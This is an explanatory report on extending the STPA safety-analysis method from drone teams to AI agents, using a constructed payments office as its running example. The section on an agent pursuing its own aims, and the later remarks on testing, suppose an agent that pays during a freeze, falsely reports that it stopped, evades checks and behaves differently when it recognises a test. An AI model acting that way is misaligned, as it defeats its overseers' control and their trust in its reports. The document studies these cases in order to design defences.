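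Many of the hazards involved several of the nine elements at once, so the elements work as prompts for analysts rather than as separate categories. For example, a trainee might misread a command because the roles have just changed. That is a problem of authority, but clearer communication or a shared understanding of the handover might also have prevented it.

Stensrud and colleagues proposed more training against active opponents, stronger fail-safe functions, and an interface that shows each task's status and who has authority over it. They conclude that the resulting constraints and training directly improved predictability, clarity of authority and the fit between operators and drones. However, they had no comparison group and report no before-and-after measurements.

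It is also hard to tell how much of this the analysis discovered. Instructors and observers had already noticed loss of radio contact, drained batteries and mismatches between what operators intended and what the drones did, and these observations prompted the study. STPA-Coordination may mainly have helped the researchers organise known problems and connect them to remedies. That is useful in a training programme, but a weaker result than predicting a hazard that nobody had seen.

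### From drone teams to AI agents

The applications above concern aircraft, drones, space systems and a laser link, not teams of language-model agents. Barrett and colleagues did study AI, but they used only basic STPA. The case for using the extensions on agents therefore depends on how well the assumptions behind them carry over.

The classification by Kopeikin and colleagues covers dynamic and improvised roles as well as prescribed ones, controllers that "meet in the field" as well as those designed together, and controllers with mixed or hostile motives. Its concepts can therefore describe a group of agents that different companies built and that divide up a job among themselves. Listing the combinations is harder, because analysts need to know which controllers there are and what each can do.

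Suppose the payments office let its four AI agents divide three jobs among themselves each morning: changing bank details, confirming accounts and paying. Any agent could take any number of the jobs, so there would be 4³ = 64 ways to divide them. In 16 of these, the same agent would both change the bank details and confirm the accounts, so an agent that believed a forged request could approve its own mistake. This can't happen in the original example, where only the human approvers may confirm an account.

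The analysts could instead list actions without naming the agents, since the rule that every change must be confirmed before any payment applies whoever does the work. This also leaves far fewer combinations to consider. Ten agents with five possible actions each have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, while five actions that anyone might take have only 32. But a list without agents can't show when an agent confirms its own change, so the analysts would need a separate rule that different agents must make and confirm each change.

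Gaps are harder to rule out when the division of work changes. In a fixed control structure, the analysts can check once that someone is responsible for each constraint. If the agents divide the work themselves, one may assume that another is confirming accounts when none of them is. A check made at design time covers only the divisions of work that the analysts considered, so a program or a person would need to repeat it whenever the agents reassign a job. Stensrud and colleagues include task reassignment during operation and trials of STPA-Coordination outside aviation among their subjects for future research.

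Agents may find it no easier to recognise authority than the Norwegian trainees did. The trainees knew the two roles and had taken a course in them, yet they sometimes confused a command with a remark from a colleague. Software could label each message between agents with its sender's authority. But if roles can change during the task, the labels have to change with them, or an agent may keep obeying a controller that has handed over its authority.

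Predictability is another weak point. Operators were unsure what the drones would do next, even though the drones' fallback procedures were fixed and reliable. A language-model agent may respond differently to the same message each time, and its supplier may update the model in between. An analyst who asks whether the payments agent would finish a batch after a freeze might learn only that it usually would. The worst case to analyse is then that it finishes the batch.

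Agents can also repeat actions far more often than the tables allow for. A row in which C, V and P each occur once doesn't cover an agent that changes an account three times while an approver is on the phone. A rule about sequences is more useful here than a list of combinations, provided each confirmation refers to one version of the account.

Designers can limit most of these difficulties by letting the agents divide only part of the work among themselves. The agents might freely share tasks such as reading invoices or drafting messages to suppliers, while changing an account, confirming it and paying it each stay with a separate controller. The eight combinations and six orders would then still correctly describe the dangerous part of the work, however the agents divided the rest. This holds only if the agents' permissions enforce the separation, because an agent that can write to the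 supplier records can change an account whether or not that is its job.

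## Explaining why a person or an AI model would act unsafely

Permissions can rule out some unsafe actions, but analysts still have to explain the ones that remain possible. In the fourth step of STPA, they write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a safe command would not prevent the hazard. Designers need these explanations because the same action can have several causes. An approver who freezes payments too late, for example, may have misjudged an alert or received it late.

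### Four classes of scenario

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sorts the scenarios into four classes by where the problem occurs in the control loop. The table applies these classes to Mars Polar Lander, where the unsafe control action is the software cutting the engines while the lander is in the air.

| Class | What is in order | What goes wrong | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
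| 1. Controller | The controller receives correct information | It gives the unsafe command anyway | The touchdown input shows that the lander is in the air, but the software cuts the engines |
| 2. Feedback | Nothing is assumed about the controller | The information does not show the true state | The lander is in the air, but the touchdown input does not show this |
| 3. Control path | The controller does not give the unsafe command | The process receives it anyway | The software leaves the engines on, but a command to stop reaches them |
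| 4. Process | The process does not receive the unsafe command | It behaves as if it had | No command to stop reaches the engines, but they stop |

The probable cause of the lander's loss belongs to class 2. In classes 3 and 4 the controller does nothing wrong, so an analyst who only asked why the controller erred would miss them. When the unsafe control action is a missing command, the controller in these two classes does give the necessary command, but it never arrives, or it arrives and the process does not respond. Thomas provides a template for each combination of the four classes and the four types of unsafe control action, 16 in all.

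### Thomas's formal procedure

The handbook by Leveson and Thomas already contains the four classes. Thomas wanted to make the search more systematic, because practitioners found the third step of STPA clear but the fourth improvised. They had been starting from an unsafe action and working backwards round a diagram of the control loop, with possible flaws marked on each part. His newer procedure goes from broad scenarios to detailed ones:

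1. The analysts fill in the template for each class.
2. They look for ways to prevent these broad scenarios.
3. They refine the scenarios by looking for specific causes.
4. They look for ways to prevent the refined scenarios.

Analysts look for solutions before detailed causes because a broad scenario is sometimes enough to find one. For example, a mechanical device that kept the lander's engines running until it touched the ground would work whatever the flaw in the software. A companion tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), refines only the scenarios that still lack a solution.

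The quickest way to refine a scenario is to ask people who know the system why it might happen, both with and without a component failing. On one real project, this took under 15 minutes for a class 1 scenario. For a more thorough search, Thomas divides the controller into six parts and asks how each part could explain the unsafe action. The answers below are invented examples for UCA-7, in which the payments agent releases a payment during a freeze, even though the approvers' command reached it correctly.

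| Part of the controller | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Responsibilities | The agent's job is to release every batch on time, with no exception for a freeze |
| Control algorithm | The agent always finishes a batch that it has started |
| Process model | The agent's records show that the freeze is over |
| Interpretation of inputs | The agent treats the freeze as applying to one supplier |
| Current state | The agent has just restarted and ignores earlier commands |
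| Other inputs | The planning agent has marked the invoice as urgent |

If a process model is false, the analysts also have to explain why. Thomas reuses the four types of unsafe action for this: the controller may not update its model, may update it wrongly, may update it at the wrong time, or may stop updating it too soon or too late. The class 1 analysis covers only the controller itself. If the cause is a false input, the analysts look for its source under class 2, so they don't write the same scenario twice.

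For class 2, Thomas suggests first assuming that the sensor works as specified. If a working sensor on the lander's leg reports a touchdown, it must have detected a vibration above some threshold. The analyst can then ask the engineers what could shake a leg that hard during the descent, and they might think of the legs unfolding or the jolt of the parachute.

This question is much better than "What could go wrong with the sensor?", but analysts still have to answer it correctly. JPL's specialists had identified this danger without the formal procedure, but were reassured by Lockheed Martin's inaccurate description of the software. Analysts who used the procedure could have accepted the same description.

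Thomas lists 14 applications of the procedure between 2016 and 2024, in fields including nuclear power, aviation, cars and software. He reports that every one found scenarios or causes that people had overlooked. These findings included catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems, caught after certification but just before operation, and software flaws that would have caused large outages about a week later. He gives no figures from a side-by-side trial, so the findings don't show how much the formal templates added to ordinary STPA. He concedes that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to learn, and says it is unclear whether it takes longer to perform.

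He also suggests that the formal structure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage. Such a proof could show that the four classes cover the whole loop, but not that the engineers had thought of every cause within a class.

### Four explanations for a late freeze

UCA-3 is that the approvers freeze payments after a batch that includes an unconfirmed account has left. In this constructed case, the records agent acts on a forged request at 10:05 and changes a supplier's account. The checking agent raises an alert at 10:10, and the supplier's invoice is in the batch that leaves at 10:45. The freeze takes effect at 10:50, after the office's usual 40 minutes, so it misses the batch by five minutes. Each class offers a different explanation:

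| Class | Constructed scenario |
|---|---|
| 1. Controller | The alert arrives at 10:10 and correctly reports the changed account, with a risk score of 8 out of 100. An approver trusts the low score, handles other alerts first and freezes payments at 10:50. |
| 2. Feedback | The office's chat system holds the alert back with other routine messages until 10:50. An approver freezes payments at once. |
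| 3. Control path | An approver orders the freeze at 10:10. The command waits behind the planning agent's messages and reaches the payments agent at 10:50. |
| 4. Process | The freeze reaches the payments agent at 10:10. The agent has already prepared the next three batches, and stops only at 10:50, after sending them and filing the bank's receipts. |

The first scenario belongs to class 1 because the text of the alert was right, although the score was wrong. Class 1 requires only that one input correctly show the situation, and other inputs may contradict it. The reason for the checking agent's low score belongs in a separate class 2 scenario. The agent may have had only the supplier record to go on, and the records agent had already changed that record.

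The fourth scenario also belongs to the loop in which the payments agent is the controller. The agent commits UCA-7 by sending the three batches, and the analysts can use the six-part table above to look for the reason.

The causes can also combine, since ten minutes in each of the four parts of the loop would add up to the same 40-minute delay. The office could separate them by recording five times: when the checking agent raises the alert, when the alert reaches an approver, when the approver orders the freeze, when the order reaches the payments agent, and when payments stop. The four intervals between these times correspond to classes 2, 1, 3 and 4, in that order.

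### Why an approver would trust a low score

"The approver trusted the score" explains only slightly more than "human error" does. Megan France, whose thesis Leveson supervised at MIT, thought STPA treated human error more carefully than older methods but gave analysts little guidance on why people behave as they do. France (2017) therefore proposed an extension, STPA-Engineering for Humans, which is meant to show why an unsafe action may have seemed appropriate to the person at the time.

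The extension grew out of work with General Motors on automated parking. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that the standard controller diagram is not specific to humans. The paper divided the human controller into a process model, the updating of that model and the devising of control actions. Analysts start from an unsafe control action, list what the person needs to get right, and then work through three questions.

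**How did the person choose the action?** The analysts ask what goals the person had, whether these conflicted with one another or with the designers' goals, and what else the person could have done. They also ask whether the person acted from habit, followed a rule or reasoned the problem through. In the constructed office, the approver has to prevent fraud but also get suppliers paid on time. The approver can stop a payment only by freezing everyone's payments, and is reluctant to do that for an alert with a score of 8. The approver may also be following a sensible-looking rule to handle the highest scores first.

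**What did the person believe?** The beliefs may concern the current state of the process, how the process behaves, or its surroundings. The approver might believe that:

- the changed account is probably genuine (state);
- the payments agent waits after a change of account (behaviour);
- no fraudster is currently targeting the office (surroundings).

Beliefs about behaviour are easy to overlook because they can be wrong even when every display is correct. Suppose the score measures only how much a request differs from earlier ones. A skilful forgery would get a low score, and the approver could read that score accurately but wrongly conclude that the request is safe.

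**How did the person come to believe it?** The approver's training may have explained what a high score means but not what a low one leaves out. Experience could then give the approver good reason to think that low scores are safe. If one low-scoring alert in 500 involves a forgery, an approver who has handled 100 of them has about an 82% chance of having seen no forgery (0.998¹⁰⁰). If a supplier later complains about a missing payment, the complaint may go to the head of finance, and the approver may never learn which alert it concerned.

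Given these goals and beliefs, leaving the alert until later was a reasonable decision. Telling the approver to be more careful would not change the score, the all-or-nothing freeze or the missing complaints. The remedy also depends on why the approver made that decision. If the approver was following a rule, the office can change the rule, but if the approver never learned what the score measured, a new rule for sorting alerts would not correct the misunderstanding.

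France applied the method to four automated parking designs with different levels of automation, to compare how each would affect safety through the driver's behaviour. She also intended it to help human-factors specialists and other engineers talk to each other. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, used scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447 to analyse how pilots control an aircraft's pitch when recovering from a stall. Explaining a known accident is an easier test than predicting a new one, because the analyst already knows what the crew did.

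*A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) applied the extension to a project at the German Aerospace Center. Stoll listed the variables in the safety pilot's mental model, looked for flaws in them, and made recommendations for design, operation and training. This is some evidence that people outside MIT can use the method, but it doesn't show that operators hold the beliefs an analyst imagines. The analyst would have to check that by interviewing or observing them.

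### When nobody wrote the process model

An analyst can read a conventional program's process model and control algorithm in its code, and can ask a person about theirs. A machine-learned controller has neither in written form. Training produces a large set of numbers that together turn inputs into outputs, and usually no line of code records "the account is confirmed" or "do not pay during a freeze".

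An analyst can still read some of an AI agent's process model. The payments agent works from its instructions, its messages and its list of confirmed suppliers. The analyst can inspect all three, but can't directly read how the AI model combines them. The analyst can also read the program that runs the AI model. If that program stores whether a freeze is on and checks this before every payment, the analyst can inspect that part of the controller as easily as the lander's software.

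For the rest, the analysts can use the terms as hypotheses about behaviour. Thomas's class 1 template requires only a correct input and an unsafe output, so they can fill it in without knowing what happens between them. Varying the inputs can narrow down the cause. For example, if the payments agent pays during a freeze only when the planning agent has marked an invoice as urgent, a conflicting input is a more likely explanation than a failure to register the freeze. Asking the agent why it paid may also help, but its explanation is another output and may not describe what produced the payment.

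*From Silos to Systems*, by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, suggests a more literal translation for a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The system's map of the environment is the process model, and its reward model is the control algorithm. This translation fits some systems better than others. A system may have no separate map. In many systems, the reward shapes behaviour during training, but a learned policy, which maps situations to actions, selects the actions in use. An analyst who read only the reward would then know what the designers encouraged but not what the system learned to do.

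### Three machine-learning systems and the PHASE guideline

The same paper tests how well STPA works on three different kinds of machine learning:

| System | Type of model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, in the Netherlands | Linear regression | A clinician, after an alarm |
| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes, in Canada | Reinforcement learning | The software, with no person in the loop |
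| Storyboards for videos | Text-to-image generation | An artist who uses the model as a tool |

The researchers found that the four steps still applied, but that the systems raised different difficulties. One was opacity, because developers could choose a model's data and design but could see and control little of what it learned. The researchers therefore drew the boundaries of their analysis around collecting data, developing the model and using it, and looked for hazards in how people did this work.

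In the sepsis case, an audit of the model alone might find its accuracy acceptable, but a clinician who trusted the alarm too much or misread it could still misdiagnose a baby. The approver's trust in a low score is a similar problem, because it depends on how a person uses a prediction as well as on its accuracy.

Complex output was hardest to handle in the text-to-image case, because people can use such a tool for almost anything. The researchers narrowed the boundary to making and publishing one kind of output, a storyboard, so that they could identify how people controlled it, such as through prompts, safety filters and the decision to publish. Readers can therefore learn little from the analysis about other uses of the tool.

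The third difficulty was uncertain capability. Retraining, an update or wider use can change what a system does faster than the organisation changes its safeguards. The paper overstates the novelty of such scenarios when it presents them as unique to AI and not typically considered in traditional STPA. The older diagram that Thomas reproduces already lists "incorrect modification or adaptation" among the flaws in a controller's decision-making. This item is more important for AI, since a supplier may update a model often and without the user's involvement. In the payments office, an update to the checking agent could change what a score of 8 means while the approvers still read it the old way.

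The researchers turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). It adapts each step of STPA:

- The losses include social harms, such as loss of privacy or justice, as well as injuries and poor performance.
- A component can change its place in the control structure. If a hospital required doctors to follow the sepsis alarm, the alarm would become a controller of their decisions.
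- Unsafe control actions may come from malfunctions, from poor design or misuse, or from bad coordination between teams.
- Loss scenarios include changes in a system's capabilities after the first analysis.

The guideline's worked example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge might enter incorrect information because they misunderstand what data the program needs. The program might also return a score without feedback on the data's quality, so nothing would prompt the judge to correct the mistake. The guideline suggests that analysts can usually find two to five such scenarios for each unsafe control action.

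The evidence from the case studies is uneven. For the sepsis system, the lead researcher relied mainly on one meeting and a published article. For the insulin system, she met two researchers monthly for eight months, and for the storyboards, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. She also carried out the analyses and developed the guideline from them, and her co-authors reviewed the work. The cases show that STPA can be applied to such systems, but they don't show that another team would find the same scenarios. The paper recommends that several analysts compare their lists.

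None of the three systems is an AI agent, unlike those that Doshi and colleagues and Carlucci and colleagues later analysed.

### From features of AI to causes

Barrett and colleagues offer analysts another kind of prompt, with tables that link features of AI to causes of lost control. Three constructed entries in that style, written for the payments office, might be:

| Feature of the AI | Part of the loop it weakens | How the approvers could lose control |
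|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read how the model reaches a decision | The approvers' process model | They predict what the agent will do from past behaviour, which may not hold for an unusual invoice |
| A supplier can update the model | The approvers' process model | They expect the agent to stop in the middle of a batch, as it did before the update |
| The agent works faster than people | Feedback and timing | It has released the payment before they read the alert |

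This approach starts from the technology, whereas Thomas's templates start from an unsafe action. It may help a team that knows little about AI, because an engineer who has never seen a model change after an update might not think to ask about it. But the entries are general, so analysts still have to connect each one to a specific unsafe control action. Otherwise they end up with a list of worries about AI that could apply to any office.

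### An AI that pursues aims of its own

The scenarios so far involve mistakes, delays and misunderstandings. A harder case is an AI agent that consistently works towards an outcome nobody assigned to it, even when this conflicts with its instructions. Such an agent might have an accurate process model and choose its actions competently. Better feedback would not correct it, and might help it reach its own goal.

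STPA can record this possibility. Thomas's six-part model of a controller includes its responsibilities, among which he counts the end states it is trying to reach. He allows for responsibilities that are fixed in the design, ones that another controller assigns during operation, and ones that the controller develops and changes itself. He doesn't discuss AI agents here, but the last kind can describe an agent with its own aims. A constructed class 1 scenario for UCA-7 would be:

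*The payments agent receives the freeze and correctly records that it is in force. It releases the payment anyway, because its training has led it to pursue a high count of completed payments, and a freeze would lower the count.*

The agent could also affect other parts of the loop. The approvers rely on it to obey a freeze, and may rely on its reports to find out whether it did. If it pursued a high count of payments, it might send the batches anyway and report that it had stopped. Analysts would normally treat the disobedience and the false report as separate scenarios, but here they share a cause and could occur together. Another check might not help for long if the agent found a way round it. Analysts therefore have to treat such an agent more like a dishonest employee than a faulty machine, and would want to confirm its reports from another source.

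Analysts don't have to settle whether an agent has intentions in a human sense, because the scenario only requires that its behaviour keep tending towards the unassigned outcome. Some people will object that this attributes too much to a program, but a more troublesome objection is that "the agent wanted to" could explain every unsafe control action in the analysis, which gives a designer little guidance. Analysts therefore need to specify what the agent is pursuing, why training or instructions might have produced that aim, and which actions and reports it would affect.

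A critic might instead say that the method is too weak for this case. *From Silos to Systems* acknowledges the argument that AI agents are inherently dangerous because people lack meaningful ways to control them, but responds that a control structure at least shows where people have control and where they don't. In the payments office, a program could cut off the agent's access to the bank without the agent's cooperation, provided the agent couldn't alter that program. If the analysts found no such control, that would be a strong reason not to give the agent the task. But they can only check the routes they know about, and a sufficiently capable agent might find others.

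STPA includes a scenario if it could lead to a loss in the worst case, without estimating how likely it is. The same list can therefore contain an agent that conceals its aims and a delayed chat message. People could accept the scenario about concealed aims as written whether they expect such aims or think them very unlikely. To estimate the likelihood, they would need evidence from outside the analysis, such as experiments on the model or records of how similar agents have behaved.

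The disagreement matters little for some decisions. Cutting off access to the bank, for example, stops the payment whether the agent misread the freeze or ignored it. It matters more when the office decides how far to trust its tests. If the agent obeys a hundred trial freezes, that is good evidence against a simple misunderstanding, but weaker evidence against the possibility that the agent can recognise a trial and behaves differently when it does.

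## Turning the findings into requirements and tests

After the fourth step, the analysts of the payments office have a list of ways a payment could go wrong. The designers now have to choose remedies, write them as requirements and check that they work.

### The order of preference among remedies

Engineers prefer some kinds of remedy to others. Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, gives the standard order: remove the hazard from the design, otherwise make it less likely, then control it if it arises, and finally limit the damage. The table applies this order to H-1, paying an unconfirmed account, with constructed remedies:

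| Preference | Remedy | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Accept bank details only in a signed contract, so that no unconfirmed account gets on file | Suppliers putting up with a new contract whenever they change banks |
| Prevent the unsafe action | Have a program refuse payments to unconfirmed accounts | The program being correct, and the only route to the bank |
| Detect and recover | Hold payments after an alert | The checking agent noticing the forgery in time |
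| Limit the harm | Cap the amount payable to a recently changed account | The office being able to bear a loss up to the cap |

The remedies lower in the table depend on more things working after something has gone wrong. A hold is useless if the checking agent misses the forgery, whereas the program's refusal works whether or not anyone notices. Leveson makes a related distinction between passive safeguards, which protect by being there, and active ones, which have to detect a condition and respond to it. For example, a railway signal that drops to "stop" when its cable breaks is passive. She adds that passive safeguards restrict the designer more and aren't always feasible.

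If the constructed office removed the hazard, a supplier whose bank had closed its account might wait weeks for a new contract while the office owed it money. The office therefore still accepts changes and relies on the second and third rows of the table.

### Three requirements for the payments office

The office adopts three requirements. The "payment program" is the ordinary software through which the payments agent reaches the bank.

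- **R-1:** The payment program must not release a payment to a changed account until an approver has confirmed that account, in a check that began after the latest change.
- **R-2:** The payment program must hold all payments within one minute of any alert from the checking agent, until an approver lifts the hold.
- **R-3:** The supplier database must report every change of account to the payments agent before the next batch leaves.

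R-1 is what Leveson calls an interlock, a device that enforces a sequence of events. She advises designing interlocks so that the dangerous function stops if the interlock fails. If the payment program can't read the list of confirmations, it should pay nobody. She also warns against treating the absence of a danger signal as proof of safety, so the program must look for a confirmation of the account, not just the lack of a reported change. When payments resume after a hold, the program must check each one again, because an account may have changed in the meantime.

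R-3 supplies the feedback missing from the control structure, but the agent could receive the report and pay anyway. R-1 would stop the payment by itself, but an agent that didn't know why the program kept refusing might never ask an approver to phone the supplier.

R-2 cuts the 40-minute delay, which let 30 to 45 payments through, to one minute. Batches leave 15 minutes apart, so at most one batch, with at most 15 payments, can leave between an alert and the hold. If alerts come at random times, 14 in 15 holds take effect before any batch leaves, and the average number of payments let through falls from 40 to one. In the earlier example, with an alert at 10:10 and the forged account in the 10:45 batch, the hold would be in force by 10:11. It still couldn't stop a payment that had left before the alert.

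The price is a new hazard, wrongly held payments. It is a form of H-2, so the analysts can record it as a sub-hazard:

- **H-2.1:** The office holds a payment that is due and safe to release [L-2].

Suppose the checking agent raises ten false alerts a day, at separate times, and an approver needs 30 minutes to settle each one. Each hold stops two batches, so ten delay 20 of the day's 40 batches, or 300 payments. Previously an approver could dismiss a false alert without stopping anything. In Leveson's example, an emergency system for destroying French weather balloons can itself do harm if someone sets it off by accident. An outsider who learned what triggers an alert could also stop the office's payments on purpose.

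The checking agent's place in the control structure has changed too. Its alerts used to be feedback, but an alert that automatically stops payments is a command. The analysts have to return to the third step and ask when giving or withholding that command would be unsafe. They might decide to hold only the payments to the supplier named in the alert, so that a false alert would hold up far fewer payments. But the office would keep paying any other accounts that the same fraudster had changed without triggering an alert, unless R-1 stopped those payments.

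The approvers also need a time limit for settling holds, like the one for lifting a freeze. Leveson notes that people are less likely to bypass a protection system if they can get back to work quickly after it acts. If holds regularly delayed the office by half a day, someone would probably find a way to switch them off.

### Tracing a requirement back to a loss

Leveson and Thomas give each requirement a code that leads back to an unsafe control action, together with the reason for it. For instance, an aircraft's crew must not power off the braking computer during automatic braking, because this would disarm the automatic braking. An engineer who saw only the rule might take it for a leftover from an older design and delete it. The links for the payments office are:

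| Requirement | Scenario | Unsafe action | Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | An approver's confirmation refers to an old account, and the payments agent pays the new one | UCA-6, UCCA-1, UCCA-2 | H-1 | L-1, L-2 |
| R-2 | An approver trusts a low score and deals with other alerts first | UCA-3 | H-1 | L-1, L-2 |
| R-3 | Nothing tells the payments agent that an account has changed | UCA-6, UCCA-1, UCCA-2 | H-1 | L-1, L-2 |

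An analyst can also follow the links from a hazard to the requirements. Starting from H-2, withholding a payment that is due, the analyst finds that none of the three requirements addresses it and two could make it worse. This is a reason to give the time limit on holds its own requirement number and to set another time limit for confirming accounts.

According to Leveson and Thomas, every planned change needs a fresh hazard analysis, and the links show how much of the old one the analysts have to repeat. Three constructed changes have quite different effects:

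- **A model changes.** The supplier of the checking agent's model updates it. The links lead to R-2, because the agent may now raise different alerts. R-1 is unaffected, since the payment program doesn't use that model.
- **A tool changes.** The records agent gets a tool that imports hundreds of accounts at once. R-1 still stops payments to them, but the approvers can't phone hundreds of suppliers before the next batch, so H-2 becomes much more likely.
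- **A permission changes.** The planning agent gains the right to edit supplier records. If the reports in R-3 came from the records agent, the payments agent would not hear of the planning agent's edits. The requirement avoids this by making the database send them.

The links lead only to what the analysts have already written. The planning agent's new permission is a control action that isn't in any earlier table, so the analysts must add an arrow to the diagram and take the new action through the third step. The analysts might not hear about gradual changes in how people work, so a company has to watch for those in other ways.

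### Enforcing requirements outside the model

A program can easily check R-1 by comparing the account number it is about to pay with the one an approver confirmed. Rules about what an agent may write in a message are harder to check. Doshi and colleagues address this problem for their calendar agent, which had revealed a user's medical appointment in an email to a coworker.

The analysts start from two losses, a leak of the user's private information and late notice to the other people at a meeting. They then ask which behaviour could cause each loss and decide which losses are worth addressing. This leads to two requirements. Emails about an event must contain only its essential details, with nothing private unless the user has authorised it. The agent must also promptly tell the other attendees when it changes an event.

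This is a shortened STPA. The paper describes no control structure and doesn't go through the four types of unsafe control action. These steps may be unnecessary for one agent with three tools, but an analysis without them would be less likely to reveal a danger that depends on several controllers, such as an account that changes after an approver has confirmed it.

A language model has to interpret words like "essential", and nobody can prove that it will always do so correctly. Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite the requirements as specifications that software can check:

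- Event details are private to people who aren't attending, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain information that is private to its recipient.
- Each change to an event must be directly followed by one email to every attendee.

The rule about privacy is a case of information flow control, in which software labels data and tracks the labels as the data move. The title of the medical appointment would carry the label "private", and so would a sentence that the agent wrote using it. If the agent tried to send that sentence to the colleague, a separate program would intercept the call to the email tool, check the label against the recipient and block the email.

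The difficulty is that a model takes in the output of all its tools as one body of text, so any private item in it may influence everything the model writes afterwards. The safest policy would forbid the agent from sending emails once it has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list them to find a clash, so this policy would also block the notices that the other specification requires. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. Developers who accept some risk could instead allow emails that follow an approved template.

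They sort actions and flows of data into four groups, which also suit the payments office:

| Treatment | Calendar agent | Payments office (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private details going into an email | A payment to a changed account that nobody has confirmed |
| Require | One email to each attendee after a change | A hold after each alert, and a report after each change of account |
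| Allow without asking | The first notice to each attendee after a change | A payment for a matched invoice to a confirmed account, with no hold in force |
| Ask a person | Whether to include private information | Whether to lift a hold |

The last two groups are meant to ensure that people are asked only when a loss is possible. People who have to confirm every action get used to it and stop paying attention. Another AI model could judge each action instead, but Doshi and colleagues think this would improve reliability without guaranteeing it, because a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once.

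Required actions need different treatment from forbidden ones. A program can block a forbidden call, but it can't make a model send an email that the model has failed to send, so R-2 and R-3 assign the hold and the report to ordinary software instead of relying on an agent to remember them.

Labels are now optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Doshi and colleagues propose making them compulsory. A label can also record uncertainty about, for example, whether an item is personal information, in which case the software could ask the user.

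So far they have built only a model of this design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length for one that breaks a rule. Without the policies, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With them, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and notify the participants. Within the lengths searched, this shows that the rules can stop the leak and still leave the agent useful. This result assumes that the labels are right and that every action passes through the check.

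This demonstration used no language model. The program that would intercept real agents' calls is future work. So are measurements of how many risky interactions the method catches, how often it interrupts users and how much it reduces usefulness.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) makes a broader proposal. It argues that developers should analyse hazards in any product that uses machine learning, but rarely do because the work is slow and needs experienced safety engineers. It proposes a modified STPA that language models partly automate, with people overseeing the critical steps. It is a position paper with a running example, and it expects this approach to save effort but has not measured whether it does. The two proposals would fit together, since this one is meant to make hazards easier to find and the other turns some of them into rules that a program can enforce.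 Neither has yet shown that developers who follow it end up with safer products.

### Testing a learned controller

Engineers can test the payment program like other software. The context table from the third step gives them 18 test cases for an invoice that is due, counting a hold as a freeze. The program should release the payment in exactly one of these cases. Engineers can also add cases for the order of events, such as an account that changes during an approver's phone call.

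A learned controller doesn't allow such a complete test, because its inputs vary continuously and nobody can read its rule. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt STPA to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. The analysts define losses, hazards and constraints as usual.
2. They divide the mission into phases instead of trying to divide the neural network into parts. The controller learns the whole task at once, but they can test it on one phase at a time.
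3. They train the controller and measure how it performs in each phase.
4. They write unsafe control actions for each phase, using the usual four types.
5. They repeat the tests with disturbances such as noisy sensors, slow motors, wind or fog, and look for the conditions that go with unsafe actions.
6. They restrict the controller to conditions in which it performs safely, or change its training and go round again.

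The fifth step replaces much of ordinary STPA's reasoning about causes. It can show that wind is associated with collisions, but not what in the network makes the controller respond badly to wind.

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that delivers a package through a forest. It had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They trained it for 20 million time steps and divided its mission into take-off and navigation, avoiding obstacles, and landing. They report results for avoiding obstacles, with 20 flights in each condition:

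| Wind (metres per second) | Successful flights past one tree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of flights. The researchers attributed most of the failures to one unsafe control action: avoiding the obstacle with the wrong strength. In the wind, the drone sometimes reacted too weakly and sometimes too strongly.

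Their results don't support their conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. One flight in 20 failed at that wind speed, and even in still air, where every flight succeeded, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree. That breaks one of their constraints and is one of their listed hazards, whether or not the drone hit anything. The near misses are also the best argument for the method, because a test that counted only successful flights would not have detected them.

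The researchers then added 3 million steps of training at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close. They don't report how the retrained drone performed, so there is no evidence yet that completing the loop makes a controller safer. They also acknowledge that a simulation may miss dangers that a real drone would meet.

### What a test can establish

If a controller's behaviour varies between runs, one failed test proves that it can act unsafely, but a series of passes only limits how often it is likely to do so. A controller that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so one that fails about 14% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all 20 tests. The drone's perfect score in still air is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about one flight in seven. With one failure in 20, the limit rises to about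 22%.

Small samples can reveal large differences. The fall from 20 successes to 11 in medium wind is very unlikely to be chance, whereas the further fall from 11 to eight could easily be. Ruling out rare failures takes far more tests. To show that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 times, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure. The payments office releases 600 payments a day, so even that rate could mean a wrong payment every other day.

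These figures hold only if the tests resemble the conditions of use. A fraudster looks for cases the tests left out, and an agent may recognise a test and behave differently. An updated model also needs new tests, since the old model's results are weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

Leveson and Thomas recommend deriving test requirements from STPA's loss scenarios. Testers can take the starting situation from the context of an unsafe control action, the standard for passing from the constraint, and the disturbance from the scenario. For R-2, the office could raise a simulated alert 90 seconds before a batch is due, while the chat system is full of messages and the planning agent has marked an invoice as urgent. The test passes if nothing leaves once the minute is up.

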